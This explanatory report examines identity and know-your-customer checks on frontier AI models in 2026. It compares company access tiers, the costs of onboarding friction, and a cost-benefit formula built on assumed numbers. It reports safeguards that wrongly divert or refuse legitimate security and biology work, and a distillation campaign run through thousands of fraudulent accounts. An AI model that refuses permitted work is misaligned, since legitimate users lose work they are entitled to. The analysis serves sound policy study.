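# How much onboarding friction society should accept for AI model access controls

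## What are access controls on AI models, and what friction do they cause?

An access control, or gate, on an AI model is any condition that a person or organisation must meet before using the model or one of its capabilities. Requiring a working email address or a payment card is a gate. In 2026, the companies that sell frontier models (the most capable models available at a given time) also ask some customers for a passport, a live selfie, a company registration number or a description of their work.

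Onboarding friction is the burden an access control places on applicants, who may have to spend time and money, provide documents, give up privacy, and face delay and uncertainty. Most applicants mean no harm, so most of the burden falls on harmless people. Whether the burden is justified depends on how much harm the control prevents, which depends on what screening reveals about applicants and where blocked applicants can go instead.

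### Why some models can have a gate and others cannot

A frontier model usually runs on computers that its owner controls. People use it through an app or through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers. Either way, every request passes through the owner's systems, so the owner can tie it to an account, refuse it, record it, or close the account.

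The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers produced by training, and anyone can copy them and run the model without permission. The developer can require people to fill in a form before downloading, but anyone who does so can share the file, and nobody can recall the copies. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) describe models on local hardware as hard or impossible to monitor, so a malicious user can adapt one unobserved. The remaining barrier is the cost of hardware, which varies enormously. At early-2025 prices, they put the graphics processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a very large open-weight model from Meta, at $200,000 or more, while a small version of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, ran on a personal computer. People can also rent the machines, and the rental company may impose its own access controls, but these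 apply only to its own machines.

Access controls are one of several defences available to the owner of a hosted model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan to combine training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what users do, and restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted groups and uses. The owner can also restrict a user's access later, for instance if the user repeatedly triggers the monitors. Refusal training alone treats all users alike. This is a problem for dual-use capabilities such as finding software flaws, which can help engineers fix the flaws or attackers exploit them.

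The usual answer is tiered access, in which stronger proof unlocks more sensitive capabilities. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes this for cybersecurity. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities to everyone, manage access to riskier ones with identity checks and fine-grained permissions, and deny the most dangerous by default to all but a few defenders. The argument against denying everything is that defenders without comparable tools would fall behind attackers, who can steal models, build their own, or use open ones just behind the frontier.

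### A know-your-customer check, step by step

The most thorough kind of access control comes from banking, where "know your customer" (KYC) rules require banks to identify customers, assess their risk and monitor their accounts. A complete check on an individual works roughly as follows.

1. The applicant supplies a name, a date of birth, an address and usually a number from a government document. The company uses these details to narrow the claim down to one person among all those it might be dealing with.
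2. The company examines the document for signs of forgery, and compares the details on it with a source it trusts, such as an official register.
3. The applicant takes a live selfie, and software compares the face with the portrait on the document. Without this step anyone holding a stolen passport would pass.
4. The company compares the name with sanctions lists, which governments publish to forbid dealings with particular people and firms. Common names produce false matches, and somebody has to clear them.
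5. The company asks what the account is for. At this point it has little to go on except the applicant's word.
6. Once the account is open, the company compares its use with the stated purpose. A bakery that moves money like a car exporter should prompt questions. So should a homework-help business whose requests to a model mostly concern the control systems of power stations.
7. The company repeats the earlier steps when its records go out of date or when something gives it reason to doubt them.

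The first three steps make up identity verification, which ties an account to a real person or registered organisation. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi et al., 2025), the standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls them resolution, validation and verification, and grades the result by level of assurance. At the lowest level, the applicant may state some of the details, which the checker then confirms against trusted records. The highest level requires the applicant to appear on site before a trained agent and give a biometric such as a fingerprint or facial image, so no phone-camera check can reach it. Phone-camera checks may also be getting weaker. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) urged standards bodies to reconsider how far they trust selfie checks without supporting evidence, because AI can now imitate a face.

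Steps five to seven turn identity verification into KYC. The international template is a rule of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that writes standards against money laundering. CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, the version published by the task force's Caribbean affiliate, requires a bank to understand the purpose of the relationship, check transactions against what it knows of the customer, and keep its records current. A bank that cannot complete these checks must refuse or close the account and consider reporting the customer.

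Organisations go through more checks than individuals. The AI company asks for the organisation's legal name, address and registration number, compares them with official records, and confirms that the person filling in the form has authority to act for it. A bank must also identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the organisation, because someone the bank would refuse could otherwise register a company and apply in its name.

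These checks can happen after signup. Where the risk is low, CFATF allows a bank to verify a customer after opening the account, for example once transactions pass a set amount. The bank is supposed to limit what the customer can do until then. An AI company could likewise let new users try the ordinary model and ask for documents only when they try to use something riskier.

KYC, borrowed from finance, fits AI imperfectly, however. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that KYC for companies renting computers to train a model covers a few large, identifiable customers running long jobs. Customers of a finished model send vast numbers of small requests, many of them written by software, which makes step six the hard one for an AI company.

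### Four things a gate can establish

An access control can establish at least four separate facts: whether the user is a real person, which person it is, whether that person has a relevant qualification, and whether the provider can trace the account's activity and keep a banned user from returning. People often speak of "verified users" as though these were a single property.

A service can verify that a user is a real person without learning who they are. Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials, which are digital tokens that an issuer, such as a government, gives to each person at most once. The holder proves cryptographically that they have a valid token without revealing which one. Each service sees a pseudonym that stays the same across visits, but nobody can link it to the holder's pseudonyms on other services, even if the service and the issuer pool their records. A forum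 could therefore limit each person to one account and keep out rule-breakers without learning their names.

Knowing exactly which person is behind an account also provides a name to give the police and gives the user a reason to hesitate. It does not show whether the person is competent or authorised to do what they ask. Temoshok and colleagues exclude that question from their standard. They say a service may use identity proofing when it decides who is suitable, but they treat suitability as a separate decision. Evidence of suitability comes from sources such as an employer, a university or a professional register.

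To trace requests, a provider has to link them to an account, which it can do even if the account has no name attached. The effect of a ban depends on how easily the user can come back. If a new account takes only a new email address, a banned user can return within minutes. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lets each person verify only one account or organisation, according to its help page *API Organization Verification*. A banned user would then need somebody else's documents to pass the check again.

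None of the four facts shows that a user has good intentions. Suppose a recently dismissed network engineer opens an account with a valid passport and a matching selfie, then uses it to break into the former employer's systems. The engineer is real, identified, well qualified and easy to trace. The check worked as designed, but it could not detect the engineer's plans. It may help an investigator afterwards, and fear of that might have deterred a more cautious person. An honest colleague whose passport expired last week would have failed the same check. *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic's equivalent page for its Claude models, explains why users might lose their accounts after passing verification, and lists repeated violations of the usage policy among the reasons.

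### What companies want the gates to do

Companies give several reasons for their gates, and a check that suits one can be nearly useless for another.

In cybersecurity, the same request can come from a defender or an attacker, so the provider needs to know about the applicant's job and permission to test a system. On *Request Daybreak Access*, the entry page to its programme for security work, OpenAI asks for identification and a professional use case, and acknowledges that it does not expect these requirements to stop all misuse. It also considers whether the applicant can strengthen the security of others, which can't be determined from a passport.

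*BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, recommends opening some sensitive material to verified scientists who work under institutional oversight, but withholding content on the most dangerous pathogens even from many of them. Checks based on institutional affiliation exist in neighbouring fields, but as of July 2026 nobody had systematically deployed them for AI biosecurity.

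Unauthorised distillation is a commercial and national-security worry. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and developers routinely do it with their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which need not look odd for a busy developer, and the individual prompts could look harmless too. Anthropic says it detected the campaigns from repetitive prompts, coordinated timing and shared payment methods across accounts. A document check on each account would have made running thousands of them more expensive, but linking the accounts to each other requires analysis of their usage.

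Export rules, sanctions and companies' own regional limits depend on nationality, location and ownership. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the company's ban to any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve, including China. An employee's selfie cannot show who owns the organisation, so someone has to trace the chain of shareholdings. A nationality rule caused a different problem in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals anywhere from two Anthropic models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to look for internal tools that called the two models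 through the API, and to consider disabling those tools until they had confirmed lawful access.

To protect minors, a provider needs to know only that a user is over a certain age. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* describes three options for users suspected of being under 18: an age estimate from a selfie, an identity document, or an "over 18" attribute from an app they may already have. An outside firm checks the evidence and tells Anthropic only whether the person passed. Requiring a passport from everyone would collect far more information than this purpose needs, and would still not show who owns the customer's employer.

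### The parts of friction

According to their help pages, Anthropic and OpenAI both require an original, physical, unexpired government document and refuse scans and mobile driving licences. Providing one takes a few minutes for someone with a current passport and a decent phone, but someone without them has to pay a fee, attend an appointment and perhaps wait weeks.

Applicants' loss of privacy outlasts the verification itself. Anthropic leaves the images with a specialist firm, Persona, and promises not to train models on them, but applicants must still trust both companies and accept the risk that someone will break into their systems. They also face delay and uncertainty. OpenAI warns that a completed verification can take time to show up in every product, and that approval for one product may not carry over to another. It does not override results by hand or give further details of a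 particular decision, although some applicants can retry or appeal. Under NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, an identity service must offer a remedy for failures, delays and difficulties, and make it easy to find. A rejection that a person can correct in an afternoon is much less of a burden than one with no explanation.

Three outcomes need names, because a count of completed checks misses much of what they cost.

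A false rejection occurs when the check turns away a legitimate applicant. For example, a newly married woman might apply under her new name while her passport still has the old one, and the software would reject her because the names don't match. Temoshok and colleagues provide for such cases with a "trusted referee", a trained person who can look at the circumstances and decide.

Abandonment happens when a legitimate applicant gives up, or never starts, because of the check. For example, a translator who wants to try a model on one difficult contract might see the request for a passport and a selfie and close the page. The company may have no record of this person, which makes abandonment harder to count than rejection.

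Displacement is the share of blocked harm that happens anyway by another route. If a shop refuses to sell beer to ten teenagers and six of them get the same amount from an older sibling, displacement is 60 percent. The shop has kept beer from only four of them, although it recorded ten refusals. People blocked from an AI model may turn to a reseller, a rival company with weaker access controls, or an open-weight model on a rented machine.

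## What do AI companies require of users in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic usually don't ask for an identity document for ordinary uses, such as help with a cover letter. They check people whose accounts look suspicious, who want certain products, or who want the models to refuse less in security work or biology. The checks are stricter for more dangerous capabilities. At the strictest level, a team that wants Claude's help to attack a power grid's defences, with the operator's permission, goes through a review involving the US government.

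### Documents and selfies

OpenAI began verifying API customers in April 2025. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*, the company blamed "a small minority of developers" who deliberately broke its usage policies, and it let each identity document verify one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI now allows each person to verify only one organisation and may block anyone who attempts several. It has also extended the check beyond the API to other products, models and programmes.

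OpenAI accepts passports, driving licences, residence permits and employment authorisation cards issued by a supported country or territory. Accepting the last two helps migrants. OpenAI does not accept temporary paper licences, so drivers waiting for a new card cannot verify with their licence until it arrives. The company checks businesses against official records and may also screen them for compliance risks. Applicants who fail, for example because of a blurry photograph, do not get the new feature but keep whatever access they already had.

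Anthropic runs a similar check through Persona, and also rejects student cards, employee badges and temporary paper documents. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, the check under a policy that took effect on 8 July was for a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. Anthropic's help page describes a wider use, in which prompts can also appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities or during "routine platform integrity checks", so a user with a clean record could receive one.

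The two companies differ most in what happens after a user fails the identity check. Anthropic allows several attempts, then lets the user submit a form to have its staff review the case. OpenAI does not override results by hand. That difference may matter more than the list of accepted documents to someone whose passport the software keeps misreading.

### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

Because defenders and attackers can send the same request, OpenAI runs a separate programme for security work. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that its restrictions had caused friction for good-faith work, and in February it began a pilot that relaxed them for people it had vetted. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products. Daybreak launched in May and added two access tiers, Blue and Red, on 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands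 Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking that a patch works. Red covers advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. Approval mostly means that models the applicant could already use will refuse less often. Red organisations can also use specialised models, starting with GPT-5.6 Cyber.

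According to OpenAI, the Blue tier on its own reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the user has the Red tier. Individuals can apply only for Blue, so a researcher working alone can pass every check available to them and still get the standard refusals on the newer models.

To qualify for Blue, an individual must be at least 18, subscribe to an eligible paid plan, switch on a setting called Advanced Account Security, and register a physical security key. The key is a small device that proves to a website that its owner is present. It must meet the FIDO2 standard, and its secret must be impossible to copy, so a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count. Applicants can start identity verification only after meeting these requirements. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to comply,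 a month longer than OpenAI first allowed.

The hardware key helps protect a verified account from being hijacked, which a passport check does not. When OpenAI introduced API verification, Avivah Litan of the research firm Gartner told IT Brew that criminals could hijack the credentials of a verified account. A password is much easier to steal than a device on someone's desk. But losing the key can cause problems. A user who loses it and uses a recovery code must wait 48 hours, and one who loses every sign-in method and every recovery code may lose the account permanently. A user with no qualifying key left can lose Daybreak approval and must then repeat the identity check.

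Some people cannot get access to Daybreak at all, because OpenAI says it cannot approve anyone outside the regions it covers, though it may expand later. As with OpenAI's ordinary identity check, support staff cannot override or explain a refusal.

Some users have also lost access without doing anything wrong. OpenAI found and corrected a technical fault in its verification process, and removed Blue access from the individual accounts affected. It apologised and called the fault its own error, but those users had to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access. OpenAI does not say how many accounts were affected.

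OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a separate process for organisations, with an intake form and a business check by Persona, followed by OpenAI's own review of eligibility and suitability. Daybreak is off by default, so an approved organisation must turn it on for particular staff or projects. Red also requires single sign-on, so staff log in through one system their employer controls. GPT-6 Cyber, the most restricted model, needs a further approval, and by default its API accepts requests only from network addresses on an agreed list. Buying a large contract does not guarantee any of this access. OpenAI states no target time for approving individuals or organisations.

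### Biology

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's family of models for life sciences research. At launch, OpenAI restricted it to qualified enterprise customers in the United States, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* now describes two tiers. Discovery supports everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. Research gives approved organisations a more capable model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, with looser monitoring than Discovery. Approval for Discovery does not extend to Research.

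To complete OpenAI's *Request access* form, an organisation must show that it does legitimate research with a clear public benefit, that it has ways to report misconduct and prevent insider misuse, with a named person accountable for safety, and that it limits access to staff with an approved need. The person who submits the form must then show government ID. Most of these requirements concern the laboratory rather than the scientist, which fits the danger because people at a well-run institution can notice a colleague's odd experiment that a passport check would miss.

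Scientists without an institution cannot apply. Laboratories at US universities have a separate academic plan, without API access, while laboratories elsewhere need an Enterprise or Business agreement. A university email address is not enough, because approval of one department does not cover others.

OpenAI has a lighter tier for organisations that want to use its general models for biology. The requirements in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* include proof of identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and a research purpose that matches the institution's mission. The customer must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. It must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over use that broke the terms, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. A large drug company will negotiate the clause or accept the risk, but a three-person start-up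 might reasonably hesitate to sign.

### Anthropic's one model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic offers its most capable model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to all users. Anthropic relaxes Mythos's safeguards for approved applicants.

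The safeguards can pass a request to another model instead of refusing it. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the previous version of Fable could look for software vulnerabilities, but the system sent certain other tasks to Anthropic's less capable Opus models. These included penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points) and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). So the gate on Mythos determines whose requests the more capable model will answer, not who can reach a separate, more dangerous AI.

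In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations that it had chosen access to its Mythos model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, which used an early version of Mythos to find flaws in critical software. More than 40 other organisations also received access. In June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200. Others spent two months lobbying for a place, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and a common complaint is that the two companies have become kingmakers in cybersecurity.

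Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for access to Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* help page, individuals can apply as well as organisations, but only for the lowest of the programme's three tiers. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) describes access more narrowly, as limited to authorised organisations.

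**Defense Access** is for incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real. Individuals show a document, may have to take a selfie, and describe their work. An organisation also supplies its registration details and attests that its staff use a second factor to log in and that it replaces its API keys, the secret strings Anthropic uses to identify which account a piece of software belongs to, at least every seven days. The tier has no default limit on users. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days.

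From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting static or long-lived API keys for this tier and will require a login method that resists phishing, such as a hardware key, which will not work on a fake website. A large company with a security department may have made these changes years ago, but a volunteer project whose scripts all use static API keys will have to rewrite them.

**Red Team Access** allows penetration testing and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, and each may have up to 75 users. They must attest to background checks, devices they control and limits on outgoing network traffic, and prove that they do this work professionally. Anthropic aims to review applications within two weeks, but high demand is making reviews take longer.

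**Specialized Access** is for testing systems such as flight software, power grids and transfers between banks. Anthropic caps it at 25 users and reviews every application in depth with the US government, with no target time for the review. Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and say what Red Team Access would not let them do. Running a power station isn't enough to qualify a company, since Anthropic considers Defense Access enough for most operators. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

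An organisation that applies for too high a tier gets any lower tier it qualifies for while it waits. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in every tier.

Biologists apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only certain US organisations could use it.

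### Google and the cloud companies

Google launched its equivalent, the Fairwind Program, in September. The program gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026). Applicants apply through their Google Cloud account team. The company runs background checks on an organisation's security history and record of ethical conduct, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page. Members must use phishing-resistant logins, track which employees use the model, and keep it within their security teams.

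Google promises to respond "as soon as we can" to partners who meet its criteria. It doesn't promise anyone else a response or describe a way to appeal. Other Google Cloud customers can scan and repair their code with Google's CodeMender tool and public models.

Customers who buy through a cloud company must still pass the AI company's own check. Amazon sells access to OpenAI's models through its Bedrock service, but a customer who wants Daybreak there still needs OpenAI's approval. Anthropic likewise requires customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to link their cloud accounts before they apply to its programme.

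The table runs roughly from the lightest check to the heaviest.

| Check | Who faces it | Proof asked | Stated waiting time | Who cannot pass | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: identity or business verification | Users of certain products, models and programmes | Physical government ID and perhaps a selfie; official records for a business | None | People without a current ID from a supported country; people who have verified another account | Retry or appeal only where offered; no manual override |
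| Anthropic: identity verification | Some flagged accounts; users of certain capabilities | Physical government photo ID and perhaps a selfie; registration details for a business | None | People without a current physical photo ID | Several attempts, then a help form |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations in defensive security | Identity or business check; description of work; login controls for organisations | Two days | Users on the free plan | Reapply after seven days |
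| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue, for individuals | Individuals in defensive security | Identity check, paid plan, hardware security key | None | Under-18s; people in regions not covered | Retry only where offered; support cannot override |
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations using general models for biology | Identity, affiliation, research purpose, misconduct and insider-risk controls | None | Individuals without an organisation | None stated |
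| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | Life sciences organisations and US university laboratories | ID, business details, public benefit, governance and security | None | Individuals; non-US laboratories without a business agreement | Follow the decision notice or contact support |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations doing advanced security testing | Intake form, business check, suitability review, single sign-on | None | Individuals | Support cannot override |
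| Google DeepMind: Fairwind | Governments, infrastructure operators, technology platforms | Background check on the organisation; phishing-resistant logins | "As soon as we can" | Individuals; organisations outside Google Cloud | None stated |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations whose core work is offensive testing | Business check, professional evidence, staff background checks, device and network controls | Two weeks, now longer | Individuals; organisations on Team plans | Reapply after seven days; keep any lower tier |
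| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Testers of critical infrastructure | Red Team controls, managed devices, single sign-on, authority to test | None | Individuals; organisations on Team plans | Reapply after seven days; keep any lower tier |

### Two applicants who want to do penetration testing

A researcher who works alone might want a model that won't refuse to help with attacks that clients have authorised on their own systems. A firm with 200 testers and an accreditation from CREST, an industry body for security testing, might want the same.

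The researcher can buy a Claude Pro subscription, photograph a passport and describe the work, and may get Defense Access within two days. Defense Access covers malware analysis and vulnerability research for bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but not penetration testing. At OpenAI, the researcher can get Blue by buying a hardware key and passing the identity check, but not Red. Some individuals have Red as an exception, according to OpenAI, but nobody can apply for it on their own behalf.

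Registering a company might help. Anthropic accepts small testing firms that lack an accreditation if they have been registered for at least a year, publish information about their services, employ two testers with offensive security certificates, and can show a recent report, contract or client reference. A one-person company cannot meet the two-tester requirement, however good its work is.

Anthropic will instead accept a single proof from a testing firm, such as a recent credit in the firm's name in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A researcher who had reported a flaw would therefore have the required evidence only if they had reported it under a company's name. The company would still need an API or Enterprise account and all the security controls, and Anthropic doesn't guarantee approval even to applicants who meet the listed conditions.

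The accredited firm can provide evidence much more easily. It sends a link to its entry in CREST's public register, which a reviewer can check in a minute. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. The firm attests to the security controls and waits two weeks or more. Then it must choose 75 of its 200 testers, and every administrator of its Anthropic account on the API console counts toward the 75. If it exceeds the limit on the console, all its workspaces lose access until it is back under the limit.

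Even then the firm cannot start on its clients' systems. Anthropic treats work for customers as external use, which needs a separate approval that takes about another week. The firm's staff must operate Claude themselves and give clients only finished work that they have reviewed. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that this is because direct access to a model carries the most risk, since a malicious user can try to steer it.

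OpenAI is stricter about work for clients. Ordinary Daybreak approval covers internal work and excludes what OpenAI calls "externally offered security services". The firm sells only such services, so it would have to turn to the separate Daybreak Partner Program. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that OpenAI has begun letting some companies use the models in work for their own clients.

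So the firm can probably get what it needs from Anthropic in about a month, with some paperwork. The researcher probably can't get it without changing how they work. The firm has the advantage because it has a public record that a stranger can verify and managers who can discipline a tester who goes too far, while honesty and skill make little difference.

### What the companies have published about results

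As of early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published no figures on how many people or organisations had applied to these programmes, been refused, appealed, or given up halfway. There was also no published failure rate for the ordinary document checks. Without these numbers, nobody outside the companies can say how often the checks turn away legitimate users.

AI companies have published some member counts. Google reported more than 650 Fairwind partners at launch, and Glasswing had reached about 200 by June. In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had signed up, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Cisco. But member counts are hard to interpret without applicant counts, since Google's 650 could be nearly everyone who asked or one in a hundred.

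Slightly more information is available on harmless requests that the safeguards catch by mistake. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, shortly before the US directive that took it offline, one of its managers told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might go to a weaker model. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that users of its coding tool could expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. In biology, the safeguards fired 85 percent less often on harmless elementary and medical questions than at Fable 5's launch.

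These are real improvements for users, but both percentages compare the new safeguards with the old ones, so they do not show what share of legitimate requests the system still diverts. The cybersecurity figure also counts all interventions, mistaken or not, and interventions fell partly because Anthropic had decided to let Fable look for vulnerabilities. The biology figure excludes professional research, which the safeguards continued to send to Opus. Scientists would most want the stronger model for that research, and Anthropic has published no error rate for it.

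## When is an identity check worth what it costs?

An identity check is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes. AI companies publish too little for outsiders to settle this for any particular gate, but writing the comparison as a formula shows which of the missing figures matter most. Averaged over all applicants, a gate does more good than harm when

p · c · (1 − d) · H > (1 − p) · (r + a) · V + k

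The left side is the harm that the gate prevents, and the right side is what the gate costs.

- **p** is the share of applicants who mean harm.
- **c** is the share of those people whom the gate stops, including any who see the check and decide not to apply.
- **d** is displacement, the share of blocked harm that happens anyway.
- **H** is the harm that each malicious applicant would do using the model.
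- **r** and **a** are the shares of legitimate applicants lost to false rejection and to abandonment.
- **V** is what an excluded legitimate user loses after turning to the next-best option. A student who switches to another free chatbot loses very little, while a security tester with no comparable tool might lose a contract.
- **k** is the cost of running the check, plus the time and money that people spend on passing it.

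"Applicants" means everyone who would have applied if the gate did not exist.

### An example with assumed numbers

All the numbers in this example are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and the calculation leaves out k at first.

Suppose a million people apply to use a general-purpose model, and 100 of them mean harm. An identity check stops 60 of the 100, but half of the harm those 60 would have done happens anyway, so the check prevents 30 people's worth of harm. It also loses 5 percent of the legitimate applicants, about 50,000 people. That is about 1,667 legitimate applicants lost for each person's worth of harm prevented.

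Whether that is a good trade depends on how much an excluded user loses and how much damage a malicious applicant would have done. If an excluded user loses $50 on average, the gate breaks even when each malicious applicant would have done about $83,000 of damage. If 90 percent of the blocked harm happens anyway, the gate prevents only 6 harms. It then excludes about 8,300 users for each harm prevented, and the break-even damage rises to about $417,000.

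The company could instead remove the general gate and put the same check on one sensitive capability, such as writing exploits. Suppose 10,000 of the original million people apply for it, including 50 of the 100 who mean harm. If the other rates stay the same, the gate prevents 15 harms and excludes about 500 legitimate users, or 33 per harm prevented. These users probably have more to lose than the average chatbot user. But even if each of them lost $1,000, the gate would break even at about $33,000 of damage per attacker stopped.

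The table also includes a general gate with a flawless document check, on the assumption that 2 of the 5 percentage points are false rejections and 3 are abandonment. This check would stop all 100 malicious applicants and reject nobody by mistake, but 30,000 people would still abandon onboarding when they saw it.

| Gate | Harms prevented | Legitimate users excluded | Exclusions per harm prevented |
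|---|---|---|---|
| On the whole model | 30 | 50,000 | 1,667 |
| On the whole model, 90% displacement | 6 | 50,000 | about 8,300 |
| On the whole model, flawless check | 50 | 30,000 | 600 |
| On one sensitive capability | 15 | 500 | 33 |

No real check could be flawless in this sense, because some malicious applicants have valid passports. Even a flawless check on the whole model would exclude 18 times as many legitimate users per prevented harm as the ordinary, error-prone check on one capability. The reason is the base rate, the proportion of malicious people among those who face the check. There are about 10,000 honest applicants for each malicious one on the whole model, but only 199 on the sensitive capability. Better document checks can raise the share of attackers stopped from 60 percent to 100 percent at most, whereas moving the check to the sensitive capability reduced the number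 of honest applicants per malicious one fiftyfold.

Checking only some users leaves half of the malicious ones unchecked. Checking everyone would prevent 15 more harms but exclude about 49,500 more people, or 3,300 for each additional harm prevented. A company might still check everyone if it thought people could do serious damage with the ordinary model.

The same arithmetic applies to checks on suspicious accounts. If a company's monitoring flags 10,000 accounts, and 50 of the 100 attackers are among them, asking only those users for a passport gives the same 33 exclusions per harm. The company would then gain more from improving the flags than the passport reader.

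Including k further favours narrow gates. If each check cost $3 in fees and time, checking a million people would add $100,000 to the cost of each prevented harm, while checking 10,000 would add $2,000.

### How many applicants mean harm?

Nobody outside the companies knows p, and the published figures leave a very wide range. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026. Anthropic had banned 1.45 million in the previous six months. The bans cover every kind of policy breach, including use from an unsupported country, and one person can lose many accounts. The nearly eightfold rise could reflect better detection or a wave of automated signups as easily as a change in what users intend.

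*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers far fewer accounts, 832 that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. This undercounts the total because the paper includes only accounts with enough detail to analyse. The two counts differ by a factor of nearly 14,000, and both leave out the people Anthropic failed to catch. The number of exclusions per prevented harm is almost inversely proportional to p, so the choice of count can make an identity check look easily justified or far too harmful.

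A low base rate also makes mistakes hard to correct. In the first example, the check wrongly rejects about 20,000 honest people and stops 60 malicious ones. If all of them appealed, staff would see about 333 honest people for each attacker, so a reviewer who assumed that everyone was innocent would almost always be right.

Targeting works only if the company can find something that separates attackers from everyone else. The amount of computing power people use is a poor way to tell them apart. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared harmful campaigns that small AI models could support with common academic and commercial uses, and found that all of the ordinary uses needed more computing power. A limit low enough to catch the attackers would therefore also catch researchers and businesses.

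The subject of a request is more informative in biology. *BioTIER* recommends leaving the biology questions it classes as harmless open to everyone, so a student asking about cell division would never face an identity check. For the sensitive categories, it warns that scientists may share credentials and that institutions vary in how well they supervise their staff. The value of c should therefore be realistic even for a well-placed check.

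### Some attackers are much harder to stop

The formula uses one value of c for all attackers, which can be badly misleading. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks separately for several levels of attacker, multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success. They assume that vetting customers would let through about 1 percent of low-skill attackers but nearly all state attackers, who can pose as legitimate users. These figures are their own guesses, and they say a proper audit would need to measure how often identity checks accept impostors.

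If the most dangerous people are also the most likely to pass, using the average harm overstates what a gate achieves. Suppose 99 of the 100 malicious applicants would each do $100,000 of damage and the last would do $1 billion. The average is about $10 million, so preventing 30 average harms seems to save about $300 million. But at 50 percent displacement, a gate that stops 60 percent of the 99 and never stops the last one saves about $3 million. The left side of the formula therefore has to be calculated separately for each kind of attacker and then added up.

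Anterola and colleagues estimate that public API access to the April 2026 preview of Mythos would add about $68 billion a year in cyber harm. To bring that below $1 billion, controls would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of what public access allows. They attribute about 73 percent of the harm to low-skill, high-volume crime such as phishing, where their assumed vetting works best, but they chose that split to fit an uncertain estimate of total cybercrime. They also set the benefit to defenders at zero and leave out legitimate users' losses, so the calculation covers only the left side of the formula.

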